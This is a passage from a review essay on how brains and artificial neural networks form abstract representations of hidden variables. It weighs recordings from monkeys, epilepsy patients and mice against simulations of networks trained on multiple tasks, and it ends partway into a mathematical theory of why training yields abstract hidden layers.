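If the monkeys rely on the abstract format, it should be weaker when they make mistakes. Bernardi and colleagues tested this in the time window before the picture appeared. They trained decoders to identify the context using only correct trials, then compared the decoders' accuracy on held-out correct trials and on error trials. They counted only errors made more than five trials after a context switch, when the monkeys should have known the new context.

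| Area | Fall in CCGP on error trials | Fall in ordinary decoding on error trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The margins are one standard deviation, estimated by repeatedly resampling the trials. All three falls in CCGP are statistically significant, and none of the falls in ordinary decoding is. But in the two frontal areas the two measures fell by nearly the same amount, and the main difference is that the estimates for ordinary decoding are about three times as uncertain. Errors were rare, and some neurons contributed as few as two or three error trials per condition. The results therefore don't establish that on error trials the brain keeps the information about context and loses only its abstract format. Showing that CCGP follows behaviour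 more closely than decoding does would require testing the difference between the two falls directly.

Even if the difference in geometry between correct and error trials were well established, it would only be a correlation. The mistake cannot have caused the change in geometry, because the activity comes before the response. But a lapse of attention could have weakened the code and, separately, caused the mistake. Nobody altered the activity to test whether that would change the monkeys' choices.

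### People who work out the context, and people who are told it

The monkeys had already mastered the task, so their recordings could not show whether the format emerges together with the ability to infer. In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024), Courellis and colleagues recorded from people while they were still learning. The participants were epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes in their brains to monitor seizures. According to *The shape of our thoughts*, the researchers' own account of the work, they recorded more than 3,000 neurons in 17 patients. The electrodes were in six areas, including the hippocampus, the amygdala (a neighbouring structure involved in emotion and value), the medial frontal cortex and the ventral temporal cortex, which processes what people see.

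The task closely followed the monkeys'. Each picture had a correct response, left or right, which earned either 5 or 25 cents. The correct response and the reward both depended on a hidden context that switched without a cue. There were again eight conditions and 35 dichotomies, so the researchers could use CCGP, PS and SD in the same way. The patients learned at different speeds, and their answers on critical trials showed whether they were inferring the new responses or learning them one by one. One patient became better at inference over three sessions.

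When patients could infer, but not otherwise, the hippocampus represented the context, and its CCGP was above chance for both the context and the pictures. The firing rates and tuning of individual hippocampal neurons also changed markedly with learning. No other area showed these effects.

This links the abstract format to inference more closely than the monkey data do, because the comparison includes people who had not yet grasped the task. But it doesn't isolate the format's role. Context could be decoded from the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex without being in an abstract format, whereas in the patients' hippocampus the context information and the abstract format appeared together. Inference might therefore depend on representing the context at all, whatever the geometry. The patients who inferred may also have been more attentive or less tired than the rest. *Abstract representational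 geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) makes a similar comparison between cases with and without inference in language models.

In some sessions the researchers explained the task beforehand, including which response and reward went with each picture in each context. In others the patients had to work this out themselves. According to *The shape of our thoughts*, the representation had the same properties in both cases. A verbal explanation can therefore produce in minutes a representation that otherwise takes many rounds of trial and error. This agrees with Yee's view that people acquire abstract concepts partly through language. However, only the uninstructed sessions are evidence that the brain can discover a context by itself, because in the others the patients were told about it.

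Finding an abstract code only in the hippocampus in the patients is hard to reconcile with the monkey results, where both frontal areas had an abstract code for context before the picture appeared. The discrepancy may reflect a difference between species, or it may reflect training, which was extensive in the monkeys and brief in the patients. A frontal code might need more practice to develop. The recording sites also matched only partly, because medial frontal cortex can include the anterior cingulate but not the dorsolateral region.

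Other recordings from patients also make the hippocampal evidence less certain. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, neurons in the medial temporal lobe, the part of the brain that includes the hippocampus, showed no sign that context influenced them, in contrast to a large literature on monkeys and rodents. The paper proposes that such context-independent responses could support inference and generalization by letting people connect facts across situations. The two results need not conflict, because a task in which the context changes every correct answer makes context useful to represent. The paper calls for experiments with matched tasks before anyone draws conclusions about differences between species.

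### How the geometry changes with learning

Wójcik and colleagues recorded from the lateral prefrontal cortex of two macaques, starting with the animals' first session on a new task. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the screen while a colour (blue or green) appeared, followed by a shape (a square or a diamond). The combination predicted whether a reward would come, according to the exclusive-or rule described earlier. As they learned, the monkeys increasingly looked away when no reward was due, which ended the trial early.

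At first, a decoder could read colour, shape and their exclusive-or from the 376 recorded neurons. Over the following weeks, it became worse at reading colour and shape but stayed equally good at reading the exclusive-or. The shapes also varied in width, which never predicted the reward, and the neurons came to carry less information about width too. As a result, shattering dimensionality (SD) fell. The prefrontal cortex seems to have started by representing a mixture of everything on the screen and then kept mainly what predicted the reward.

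CCGP for the exclusive-or also rose strongly, but this is weak evidence of abstraction because the exclusive-or matched the reward exactly. Neurons that only signalled an expected drink would produce the same result. Wójcik and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, in which two new colours, pink and khaki, took over the roles of blue and green. The colour is a visible context that determines which shape will lead to a reward. Before the shape appears, the monkey knows the context but can't yet predict the reward, so an expected drink can't explain activity at that point.

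In the first stage of learning, a decoder fitted to distinguish blue from green could tell pink from khaki only slightly better than chance. By the last stage, it did so as well as an ordinary decoder. Ordinary decoding of the context had not changed, so the information was there from the beginning, and over several weeks the monkeys acquired a common format for the old and new colours. Single neurons showed the same development. The correlation between neurons' context preferences in the old colours and in the new ones rose from −0.15, which is not distinguishable from zero, to 0.37.

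The monkeys' behaviour improved sooner than this. In the first three sessions with the new colours, they were better at abandoning unrewarded trials than in the first three sessions of the original task. From the first stage, the exclusive-or transferred between the two sets of colours, perhaps because the shapes were the same. So the early advantage probably did not depend on a fully shared code for context.

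These monkeys ended with a low SD, while Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys had a high SD after much practice. Wójcik and colleagues attribute such differences to training. In their task, the same features mattered throughout, and width never did. In a task with alternating blocks, a feature may be unimportant now but essential fifty trials later, so it is useful for the brain to keep it available. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet compared the two kinds of training in the same animals.

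Recordings from rats give similar evidence about learning. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* analyses recordings from rats that learned to alternate between the arms of a maze over eight sessions. The error of linear decoders for position and velocity fell in both the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, and it accounted for about half of the variation in performance between sessions. But the rats' position was directly observable, so the result concerns how well neurons organize observable variables, not whether they discover hidden ones.

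Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) can follow learning in healthy people. It is less precise than recording single neurons because it measures changes in blood oxygen, which reflect the combined activity of very many neurons. In *Dynamics of neural representations that support generalization under continual learning*, Kimmel, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) scanned 41 people performing a version of the reversal task. The context switched about every 25 trials, and each of the four sessions used new pictures. Participants could therefore learn single associations, then that the associations change together, and finally a structure that carries over to new pictures.

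To separate these three kinds of learning, Kimmel and colleagues fitted a model to each participant's choices. The model keeps a table M with one row and one column for each of the eight combinations of picture, action and outcome. An entry gives how often the model expects to meet one combination in the near future, given that it has just met another. Trials of one context tend to follow one another, so the table gradually comes to group the combinations by context. After each trial, the model updates the table roughly as follows:

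new M = M + α · (surprise on this trial) + ω₁ · (pull towards M's own main pattern) + ω₂ · (pull towards the previous session's M)

The α term represents learning which combinations follow which. The ω₁ term strengthens regularities that hold across both contexts. The ω₂ term rotates the old table to fit the new pictures, then applies it as a guide. The size of each term shows how much that kind of learning contributed on a given trial.

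Across sessions, participants' choices depended less on single associations and more on the structure they brought from earlier sessions. Signals in the hippocampus, amygdala and orbitofrontal cortex (the part of the frontal lobe above the eyes) followed the ω₂ term more closely than the other two terms. This difference grew from session to session in the hippocampus, the orbitofrontal cortex and the entorhinal cortex, which provides much of the hippocampus's input. Participants with a stronger ω₂ signal in the orbitofrontal cortex also did better on trials that required inference.

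Kimmel, Stachenfeld and colleagues give a further account of the work in *Neural representations supporting generalization under continual learning*. They note that earlier recordings had shown the product of abstraction but not the process. Their own scans do follow the process, but only through the model. They tested whether the signal rose and fell with changes the model predicted, and did not measure the geometry of the activity directly. The evidence is therefore only as good as the model's division of learning into three parts.

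### A new problem with the same structure

The monkeys in the reversal task always used the same button. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* that a transferable code in the hippocampus might still depend on the physical controls when all conditions share them. They tested mice on problems that kept the same rules but moved everything to a different place.

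A mouse started each trial by poking its nose into a lit port, then chose between two other ports. In the recording sessions, one of these gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. Once the mouse consistently chose the better port, the probabilities reversed. After several reversals, the mouse moved on to a new problem with a different layout of ports. Over ten problems, the mice adapted to reversals in fewer and fewer trials and made fewer pokes in the wrong order. They had evidently learned something about the task's structure that didn't depend on where the ports were.

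Samborska and colleagues then recorded 556 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex of four mice and 345 in CA1, part of the hippocampus, of three other mice. Each session contained three layouts. One choice port, A, stayed in the same place, while the starting port and the other choice port, B, moved. In some layouts the place that had served as B became the starting port, or the reverse, which separates the physical place from its role in the task.

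In the prefrontal cortex, many neurons responded to the same event in every layout. For example, some fired whenever the mouse started a trial, wherever the starting port was. Hippocampal neurons were more likely to fire at a particular place regardless of its role in the task, or to change their response completely. Decoders trained on one layout and tested on another made errors that reflected this difference. Those using prefrontal activity usually confused A with B, which occur at the same stage of a trial, while those using hippocampal activity tended to predict whichever event had occurred at that physical port in the training layout.

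Port A provides a stricter test because its location and role were the same in all three problems. The hippocampus still represented choosing it differently from one problem to the next, while the prefrontal cortex did not. Differences in movement probably don't explain this, because the result held when Samborska and colleagues controlled statistically for the position, speed and acceleration of the animal's nose. The hippocampal activity also changed abruptly when a new problem began, which argues against a slow drift in the recordings.

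They also asked whether each area represents the same events with different neurons in different problems. They decomposed the activity in each problem into patterns over time and groups of neurons that rise and fall together. The patterns over time carried over perfectly between problems in both areas, and even between areas and animals, because every trial had the same sequence of events. The groups of neurons carried over much better in the prefrontal cortex. A study that looked only at the patterns over time would have found equal generalization in both areas and missed this difference, which matters because a downstream neuron receives its input from particular cells.

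The prefrontal and hippocampal codes differed in a similar way for the animal's running estimate of which port was better. Like the monkeys' context, this estimate can't be inferred from any single event, because it depends on choices and rewards over many trials. The prefrontal code for it was similar across problems at both choice ports, while the hippocampal code was similar only at port A, which had not moved.

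The variables that had to be ignored were different in the mice than in the monkeys and patients, which may explain why the results seem reversed. In monkeys and patients, the hippocampus had the more dependable abstract code for context. A monkey's hippocampus could code the context in the same way for different pictures and rewards, but the task always used one screen and one button. In the mice, the surroundings of the task changed, and the hippocampus has long been known to distinguish places. Samborska and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex holds the structure common to related problems, while the hippocampus ties it to the details of the present one. On that account, an area is abstract with respect to some changes and specific with respect to others, so a CCGP value is hard to interpret without knowing which conditions the researchers varied.

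### A position code that transfers to some agents only

An experiment on people shows the same thing within a single brain area. Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 patients playing a video game. The game had one or two fleeing squares, the prey, and each player used a joystick to chase one of them. The "chosen" prey is the one the player eventually caught. Many neurons responded to the position of several agents at once, with 29.5% following the player's own position, 26.3% that of the chosen prey and 19.0% that of the unchosen prey.

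The brain must not confuse its own position with that of another agent, but it would be useful to apply what it knows about space to both. In the population activity, the codes for different agents lay largely in separate subspaces, but a linear transformation could partly predict one code from another, which suggested a compromise. To see whether the codes also shared a direction, Chericoni and colleagues fitted a decoder to tell left from right for one agent and tested it on another. For a smaller group of patients, they included the position of the player's gaze.

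| Decoder fitted to | Tested on | CCGP |
|---|---|---|
| own position | chosen prey | 0.73 |
| own position | unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| chosen prey | unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| gaze | own position | 0.79 |
| gaze | chosen prey | 0.62 |
| gaze | unchosen prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

The values of 0.32 and 0.26 are well below chance, so the decoder usually swapped left and right. Chericoni and colleagues count this as generalization with an inverted axis, and the codes are indeed systematically related. But a downstream neuron with fixed weights would get the unchosen prey's side wrong about 70% of the time, unless another signal reversed its output for that agent. By the definition of an abstract format used so far, the player, the gaze and the chosen prey share a code for position, but the unchosen prey does not share it.

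The game itself may have produced part of this pattern. A player chasing one prey is often on the same side of the screen as that prey, and looks there too. If the other prey tends to be on the opposite side, a neuron that responds only to the player's own position will appear to respond to the unchosen prey in reverse. The maps of single neurons provide some support for this explanation. Chericoni and colleagues estimated them with a statistical model that accounts for overlap between the agents' positions, and the maps for the player and the unchosen prey were slightly similar on average (0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1) rather than reversed. The two analyses are not equivalent, since one compares whole maps and the other compares only left with right. A version of the game in which the prey's positions were independent of the player's would show how much of the transfer and the inversion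 comes from the neurons rather than the game.

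## Do artificial networks become abstract when they learn several tasks?

Recordings can show that a brain represents a variable in an abstract format, but they rarely show what in the animal's experience produced it. Researchers choose an artificial network's inputs, tasks and feedback, so they can change one at a time and see when the format appears.

Bernardi and colleagues started with a network that reads handwritten digits from 1 to 8 and has two hidden layers of 100 units each. Its outputs indicate whether the digit is odd or even and whether it is small (1 to 4) or large (5 to 8). Eight digits give 35 dichotomies, as do the eight conditions of the monkey task. No dichotomy stands out in the images themselves, except where digits happen to look alike, as 1 and 7 do. Parity and size both group digits that look quite different, much as context groups quite different trials.

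After training on about 48,000 images, the network's second hidden layer had cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) above the range of the geometric random model only for parity and size. A linear decoder could also read all 35 dichotomies from this layer, and shattering dimensionality (SD) was 0.96, so ordinary decoding would not have revealed which two variables the network had learned to output.

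The high SD also means that the network could have done the task without an abstract format, since eight unrelated patterns would have worked just as well for the output units. Training produced the format anyway. However, parity and size were the training labels, so the experiment shows only that a network arranges its activity around the variables it is trained to output. It is still a good check on the measures.

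### The monkeys' task in simulation

Context is a harder case because the network never has to output it. In Bernardi and colleagues' simulation of the monkey task, each trial has two steps. The network first receives the picture, action and outcome of the previous trial and must wait. It then receives the new picture as well and must hold or release. It loses one point for a mistake and gains one point or none for a correct response, depending on the picture. The network learns from these points by deep Q-learning, estimating the future reward of each possible action.

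No input or output unit represents context, but the network can infer it from the previous picture and the correct response to that picture, because every picture requires opposite responses in the two contexts.

Bernardi and colleagues trained 100 of these networks from different random starting weights. In a considerable fraction of them, but not all, the last hidden layer reproduced the main features of the recordings from before the new picture appeared, with context, value and action all in an abstract format.

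Besides maximizing reward, the networks also had to keep enough information in the last hidden layer to reconstruct all the inputs from weighted sums of its activity. This requirement directly favours the previous action and outcome, which are inputs, but not context, so the result for context is more impressive.

Bernardi and colleagues also trained 100 networks by giving them the correct action and outcome on each trial. Value became more abstract when the context switched more often, which makes sense because an unexpected outcome signals a switch. But networks that represented value more abstractly tended to represent context less abstractly.

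### Tangled inputs and many tasks

Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, studied how many tasks a network needs to learn before it becomes abstract. Their stimuli varied along five continuous dimensions. If the stimuli were berries, two of these dimensions might be colour and shape.

A list of five numbers is already abstract, so Johnston and Fusi first tangle it. A separate network converts the five numbers into the activity of 500 units. It must preserve enough information to recover the numbers, but it must also spread the activity over as many dimensions as possible. The measure of this spread is the participation ratio:

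PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one of its principal directions. Five directions with equal variance give a ratio of 5, while the tangled activity has a ratio of about 190. Only about 4% of the units respond to any one stimulus, and they respond to particular combinations of values. A decoder fitted to stimuli from one half of the five-dimensional space works well there but much worse in the other half.

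A second network receives this tangled activity and learns P yes-or-no tasks at the same time. The correct answer to task i is

sign(aᵢ₁x₁ + aᵢ₂x₂ + … + aᵢ₅x₅)

where x₁ to x₅ are the five variables and the a's are random numbers fixed in advance. Each task thus divides the space with a flat boundary in a random direction. Whether a berry is edible, for example, might depend on a weighted sum of its colour, shape and other properties. The feedback gives only the side of the boundary, not the distance from it.

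Johnston and Fusi then apply two tests to the last hidden layer. The first, which is nearly the same as CCGP, fits a decoder for a new category in one half of the space and tests it in the other. The second fits a linear regression in one half to predict the values of the variables, and scores its predictions in the other half by r², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The second test is stricter because it requires recovering the magnitudes of the variables, which the feedback never included.

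With one task, the activity collapses onto a line, which is enough to answer yes or no. With two tasks, it spreads into a plane. Once there are clearly more tasks than variables, both scores come close to their maximum. Johnston and Fusi also tried three less convenient kinds of training.

| Training | Tasks needed for over 90% accuracy in the untrained half | Tasks needed for r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
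| Standard tasks | 8 | 9 |
| Unbalanced tasks, with one answer more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
| Each task gives feedback in only half of the space | 14 | 14 |
| Each stimulus comes with feedback on only one task | 11 | 14 |

These numbers are small because the tasks overlap. If the boundaries of two tasks meet at an angle of θ degrees, the correlation between their correct answers is 1 − θ/90, so two tasks at 60 degrees have a correlation of one third. At most five directions in a five-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so the answers to twenty tasks still vary mainly along five dimensions. Training strengthens activity along these dimensions because that activity helps with all the tasks. With fewer than five tasks, the network doesn't need to represent the whole space.

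To remove the overlap, Johnston and Fusi designed "grid" tasks. They divided the range of each of the five variables into two or three parts, which gives 32 or 243 compartments, and randomly assigned one of the two answers to each compartment. The answers to different grid tasks are nearly uncorrelated, so each new task adds roughly one dimension. Networks trained only on grid tasks did not develop a strongly abstract representation of the variables.

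Adding grid tasks to ordinary ones reduced abstraction much less. Networks that learned 15 ordinary tasks stayed strongly abstract even when they also learned more than 45 grid tasks. Johnston and Fusi explain that all the ordinary tasks share one structure, while each grid task adds a small distortion. The resulting representation resembles the distorted square, which supports both transfer and many different readouts.

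By the same reasoning, if an animal learns several tasks that depend on only three of five variables, those three should become abstract. The other two should remain in the neural activity, but not in an abstract format.

### Images, rewards and new tasks

Artificial inputs might have made the problem too easy, so Johnston and Fusi also used pictures of chairs and of simple flat shapes. A network already trained to recognize objects converted each picture into a list of features, and a small network then learned the tasks from these features. The tasks depended on position and on either the rotation of the chair or the size of the shape. Neither the pixels nor the features represented these variables abstractly. After the small network was trained on the tasks, categories transferred well and r² was moderately high. Its representation was still fully abstract for shapes it had not seen during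 this training, but only partly abstract for new chairs.

When the input folded back on itself so much that even an ordinary linear decoder performed poorly on it, the network still learned to transfer categories, but r² could stay at chance. Johnston and Fusi suggest that the brain may have to expand such inputs into many dimensions before it can compress them into an abstract format.

Animals rarely receive the correct answer to every question, so Johnston and Fusi repeated the experiment with reinforcement learning. One network chose the answers, and for each task another network learned to predict the reward for those answers. Some tasks were still unlearned when training ended, but the representation became fully abstract with about ten tasks.

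An abstract format should also make new tasks easier to learn. Johnston and Fusi trained a network on ten tasks, then fitted a linear decoder for an eleventh using a limited number of examples. The decoder performed nearly as well as one with direct access to the five variables, even when all the examples came from one half of the space and the test stimuli came from the other.

Johnston and Fusi compare their network with the βVAE, which learns without task labels. The βVAE compresses each input into the activity of a small layer and reconstructs the input from it. A penalty pushes the activity of this layer towards a standard normal distribution, and they trained versions with different values of β, the strength of the penalty. The comparison is uneven because their own network receives labels that depend on the variables. The βVAE is also designed to produce something more specific, one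 unit per variable, while their tests allow any rotation of the activity.

Johnston and Fusi also trained their network to reconstruct its input, so that they could compare it with a βVAE at generating pictures. They used two shapes to find the direction in the network's activity that corresponded to size, then moved the activity for a third shape along that direction. The network then drew the third shape larger or smaller. They tried many other architectures for the βVAE in this comparison, but none improved its results.

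### Noisy evidence over time

Johnston and Fusi's networks receive each stimulus once and without noise. Animals often have to combine uncertain observations, as when they judge a movement in poor light. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2025) extended the result to this situation, using recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models.

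The variables keep the same values throughout each trial. The network receives 20 noisy observations of them, each first scrambled by a fixed random network. At the end of the trial, the network has to output which side of each of several flat boundaries the true values are on.

Vafidis and colleagues tested recurrent networks with two variables by dividing the plane of possible values into four quadrants. They fitted a linear decoder to the hidden activity in three quadrants and tested it in the fourth. The median r² across five networks was 0.96, compared with 0.97 for a decoder fitted in all four quadrants. The abstract format appeared once there were at least as many tasks as variables, and the small drop in r² in the fourth quadrant shrank as the number of tasks grew. Transformers generalized better, and they represented the variables along nearly perpendicular directions with only as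 many tasks as variables, whereas recurrent networks needed more. The result also held when the variables were correlated, when the networks learned the tasks in alternation, and when they set their own response times.

Noise is useful here because it makes the answers more informative. Suppose each observation has noise with a standard deviation σ, and the average of t observations lies at a distance d from a boundary. With no other information, the probability that the true value lies on the same side is

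Φ(d√t / σ)

With σ = 0.2 and t = 4, this is 84% at a distance of 0.1 and 98% at a distance of 0.2. A network that outputs the right probability must therefore carry information about the distance. The distances from two boundaries that cross fix a point in the plane, just as the distances from two walls fix a position in a room. Without noise, both probabilities would be 100%, so they would carry no information about the distance.

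Vafidis and colleagues use this idea to prove that any optimal classifier in this setting must contain an estimate of the variables. The proof requires noise, but Johnston and Fusi's trained networks became abstract without it.

### How much do the tasks supply?

The word "naturally" in the title of Johnston and Fusi's 2023 study needs some qualification, because the training labels together contain a good deal of information about all five variables. The network never receives the variables' values, and no single label gives one, but every standard task is a simple function of them. With eight tasks, the labels are the signs of eight different weighted sums of the same five numbers. The multi-task network of Vafidis and colleagues learns from the same kind of label.

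The network recovers a flat five-dimensional space, but nothing in training distinguishes the researchers' chosen variables from other directions in that space. Johnston and Fusi draw all five variables from the same normal distribution and choose the task boundaries in random directions. Suppose x₁ is colour and x₂ is shape. Replacing them with (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 would leave the statistics of the stimuli and tasks exactly the same. Colour is therefore one direction among many, and the researchers find it by fitting a decoder to colour labels. In the digit network, by contrast, the outputs do single out parity and size.

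The result is still not trivial, because the input was badly tangled and the network could have solved the tasks while leaving it that way. The network also recovered magnitudes from feedback that contained only signs. But a network becomes abstract on the condition that it has to make many decisions that depend roughly linearly on a few shared variables. Johnston and Fusi accept this condition, and take the failure of the grid tasks to produce abstraction to show that networks learn such variables because they are useful for related tasks, "rather than for their own sake".

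The decisions an animal faces may meet the condition only some of the time. Ripeness affects many decisions about fruit in much the same way, which fits. But other decisions depend on combinations of features, such as an exclusive-or of colour and size.

The network in Bernardi and colleagues' simulation of the monkey task comes closer to discovering a variable on its own, because context is neither an input nor a label. But the correct response depends on context, so the task still supplies it indirectly. None of these experiments shows a network forming an abstract representation of something that makes no difference to its training objective.

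### When the rule depends on context

A single stimulus may call for different responses at different times. *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2024) gives the example of a shopper choosing bananas, where the right ripeness depends on whether the bananas are for a snack now or for tomorrow.

In their 2023 study, some tasks gave feedback in only half of the space, but each task had a single boundary. In the new study, the same output has to use a different boundary in each of two contexts. A linear readout then usually can't get the answer from a representation in which ripeness and context have separate, independent directions, just as it can't compute an exclusive-or from the corners of a flat square.

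A network with one hidden layer can solve a task that depends on context in three ways. It can use different units in each context, which Johnston and Fusi call explicit modularity. It can use the same units in both contexts but keep the activity for each context in its own subspace, which they call implicit modularity. Or it can respond to combinations of variables without any structure based on context.

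Johnston and Fusi trained networks on stimuli with three variables relevant to the decision and four irrelevant ones. They varied how thoroughly the input mixed these variables and how many tasks the network had to learn in each context.

| Input | One or a few tasks per context | More tasks per context |
|---|---|---|
| Each variable has its own direction | separate units | separate units |
| Variables thoroughly mixed | no structure based on context | separate subspaces |

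Dividing the problem by context always works, because each task has a flat boundary within a context. Dividing it by another variable, such as the size of the fruit, may also work for one task, but each additional task rules out more of these alternatives until only context is left. When the input is thoroughly mixed, a linear readout can already solve every task, so the network doesn't need to divide the problem. With more tasks, though, it still learns the structure that the correct answers share.

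The solution a network reaches also depends on how fast it learns from different parts of its input. Most of the inputs combine a simple part, in which each variable has its own direction, with a mixed part. Separate units appear when the network learns faster from the simple part than from the mixed part.

In *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*, Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) found that the geometry a network learned in context-dependent tasks also depended on the variance of its initial weights. Activity in the frontal and parietal cortex of people doing the same tasks resembled that of networks whose initial weights had low variance.

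*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) identifies another influence, the range of combinations in which the variables occur. Its theory predicts that variables get separate units if these combinations are spread widely enough, even when the variables are not statistically independent. The theory can also explain why neurons in the entorhinal cortex mix information about space and reward in some recordings and separate it in others.

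Johnston and Fusi (2026) revise their account in *When and why modular representations emerge*, extending the claim from context-dependent tasks to complex behaviour in general. They still find that separate groups of units emerge only when the input is low-dimensional. Producing these groups requires no anatomical constraints.

Johnston and Fusi report that both modular solutions are abstract, but whether they are abstract depends on which conditions change. If a network uses completely separate units for the two contexts, a decoder for ripeness fitted in the snack context relies on units that are inactive in the other context, so it cannot transfer there. It may still transfer from small fruit to large fruit within the snack context. Learning several tasks therefore doesn't push a network towards a single code that holds under all conditions. When two contexts require conflicting responses,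 the useful solution is to keep part of the code specific to each.

### The right output from a disorganized network

These experiments mainly examine the activity of trained networks, and provide less evidence about whether the weights that produce it are well organized. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that conventional training often leaves the weights disorganized, even when the network performs perfectly. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, and entangled if functions that should be independent interfere with one another.

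The main example is a small network that draws a skull. It takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. The activity of each hidden unit can also be displayed as a picture, which shows how the network builds up the skull.

The original network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed users 15 pictures at a time. Users picked the ones they liked, and the site made altered copies of the networks that generated them. This process produced the skull without anyone setting out to make one. Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved network into an equivalent layered one. They then gave a second network the same architecture but random starting weights, and used gradient descent, the usual method of making small corrections to the weights, to train it to reproduce the skull. The two networks'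 outputs look identical.

The networks differ greatly inside. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and the mouth. The trained network has a patchwork of patterns and no clear symmetry until the output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can alter the height of the mouth or make the skull wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder pictures, and the disorder also appeared in networks with a more standard type of unit.

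Single units can look mixed even in an abstract representation, as in the rotated square, so the trained network might still be orderly along directions other than its individual units. To check this, Kumar and colleagues examined the principal directions of the activity and also changed the weights along random directions. The trained network still looked disorganized, while the evolved one still produced meaningful variations.

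Kumar and colleagues argue that how a network represents something internally matters even when its output is right, because it affects what the network can learn next. A network that represents symmetry once can change both sides of a face together, but one that learned each side separately has to change each on its own. This is plausible, but the skull experiment shows only the effects of changing weights, not a failure to learn a new task.

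The comparison also favours the evolved network in some ways. Picbreeder users repeatedly chose among altered copies, so networks whose alterations produced attractive pictures had more descendants. The network trained by gradient descent underwent no such selection. It was given the correct colour for every pixel of one fixed picture, so nothing rewarded it for using the same mechanism on its two sides. Kumar and colleagues limit their claim to conventional training towards a single fixed objective and do not blame gradient descent as such.

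Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models is much weaker. GPT-3 (2020) correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but when given 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. Kumar and colleagues infer that it used different mechanisms for the two sums, but the errors alone don't establish this. They acknowledge that such errors can disappear in larger models but argue that the underlying fracture, the use of separate mechanisms for the same kind of sum, may remain. If so, correct answers can't refute the hypothesis, and researchers have to test it by examining the models' internal workings.

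The skull is consistent with the results on multiple tasks, because Johnston and Fusi's networks also failed to become abstract when they had only one task. But a high CCGP alone would not rule out fractured mechanisms, because CCGP describes the activity of an intact network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) develops this point in causal terms, arguing that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still behave differently when someone intervenes on them. Researchers could connect the two lines of work by training networks on one, five and fifteen tasks, changing their weights one at a time, and checking whether the effects become more orderly as CCGP rises.

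## Why does training produce abstract representations, and when does it stop short?

Simulations show that networks often develop abstract representations when they learn suitable tasks, but they can't prove that this must happen. In *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025) prove that for one kind of task, every optimal solution has a perfectly abstract hidden layer. Yang and colleagues calculate how coding directions change during training in a simpler network, and the conditions under which they don't become fully parallel.

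### A task whose answers are the variables

In the theorem, each example has several labels, each +1 or −1, and every combination of labels is equally common. The network has one output per label, so it is trained to output the variables directly. Bernardi and colleagues' digit network is close to this case, because each combination of parity and size applies to two of its eight digits. Johnston and Fusi's multi-task networks are not close to it, because each of their labels depends on a mixture of variables.

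The hidden layer consists of ReLU units, which replace every negative total with zero. Training minimizes

squared error + λ₁ · (sum of squared weights and constants of the hidden units) + λ₂ · (sum of squared output weights)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are small positive numbers. Without the last two terms, countless hidden arrangements would give the right answers equally well. The penalty singles out those that need the smallest weights.

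In the basic case the inputs are "whitened", meaning they all have the same length and lie at right angles to one another. Every pair of inputs is then equally similar, so the hidden layer can't become abstract by copying the arrangement of its inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that if the hidden layer has at least two units per label, its parallelism score (PS) is exactly 1 at every global minimum, meaning every setting of the weights that gives the lowest possible loss.

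### Why the abstract solution is the cheapest

A small example shows where the advantage comes from. It has four whitened inputs of length 1, two labels and equal penalties on both layers. One network gives each input its own hidden unit. Another has one hidden unit for each value of each label. If the inputs were digits, one unit would respond to odd digits and another to small ones. Both networks have four hidden units and get every label right.

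The first network has eight output weights, because every hidden unit connects to both outputs, while the second has four, because each unit connects to only one. The first network needs less weight on the input side, because each of its units responds to only one input. But a unit that responds to several inputs can use smaller weights by relying on its constant, which raises its total for all inputs at once. With the best scaling, the squared weights and constants add up to about 10.1 in the first network and 8.8 in the second. Without the constants, the two sums would be equal.

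The second network is more efficient than the first, and it is also the abstract one. Its four patterns of activity form a flat square, which gives a parallelism score (PS) of 1, while the first network's four patterns are all equally far apart, which gives a PS of 0.

The proof also has to rule out every other arrangement. It starts by eliminating the weights. For any hidden activity, one formula gives the best output weights, and another gives the smallest input weights that produce the required totals. The loss then depends only on the totals, so each hidden unit can be described by a list of its totals, one per training example.

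Only the number of units with each list matters, not which units they are, so Wang and colleagues describe the whole network by a distribution over possible lists. They allow any distribution, including ones that no finite network could have. This makes the problem convex, which means that any solution that can't be improved by a small change is the best possible one. That isn't guaranteed when the problem is stated in terms of weights.

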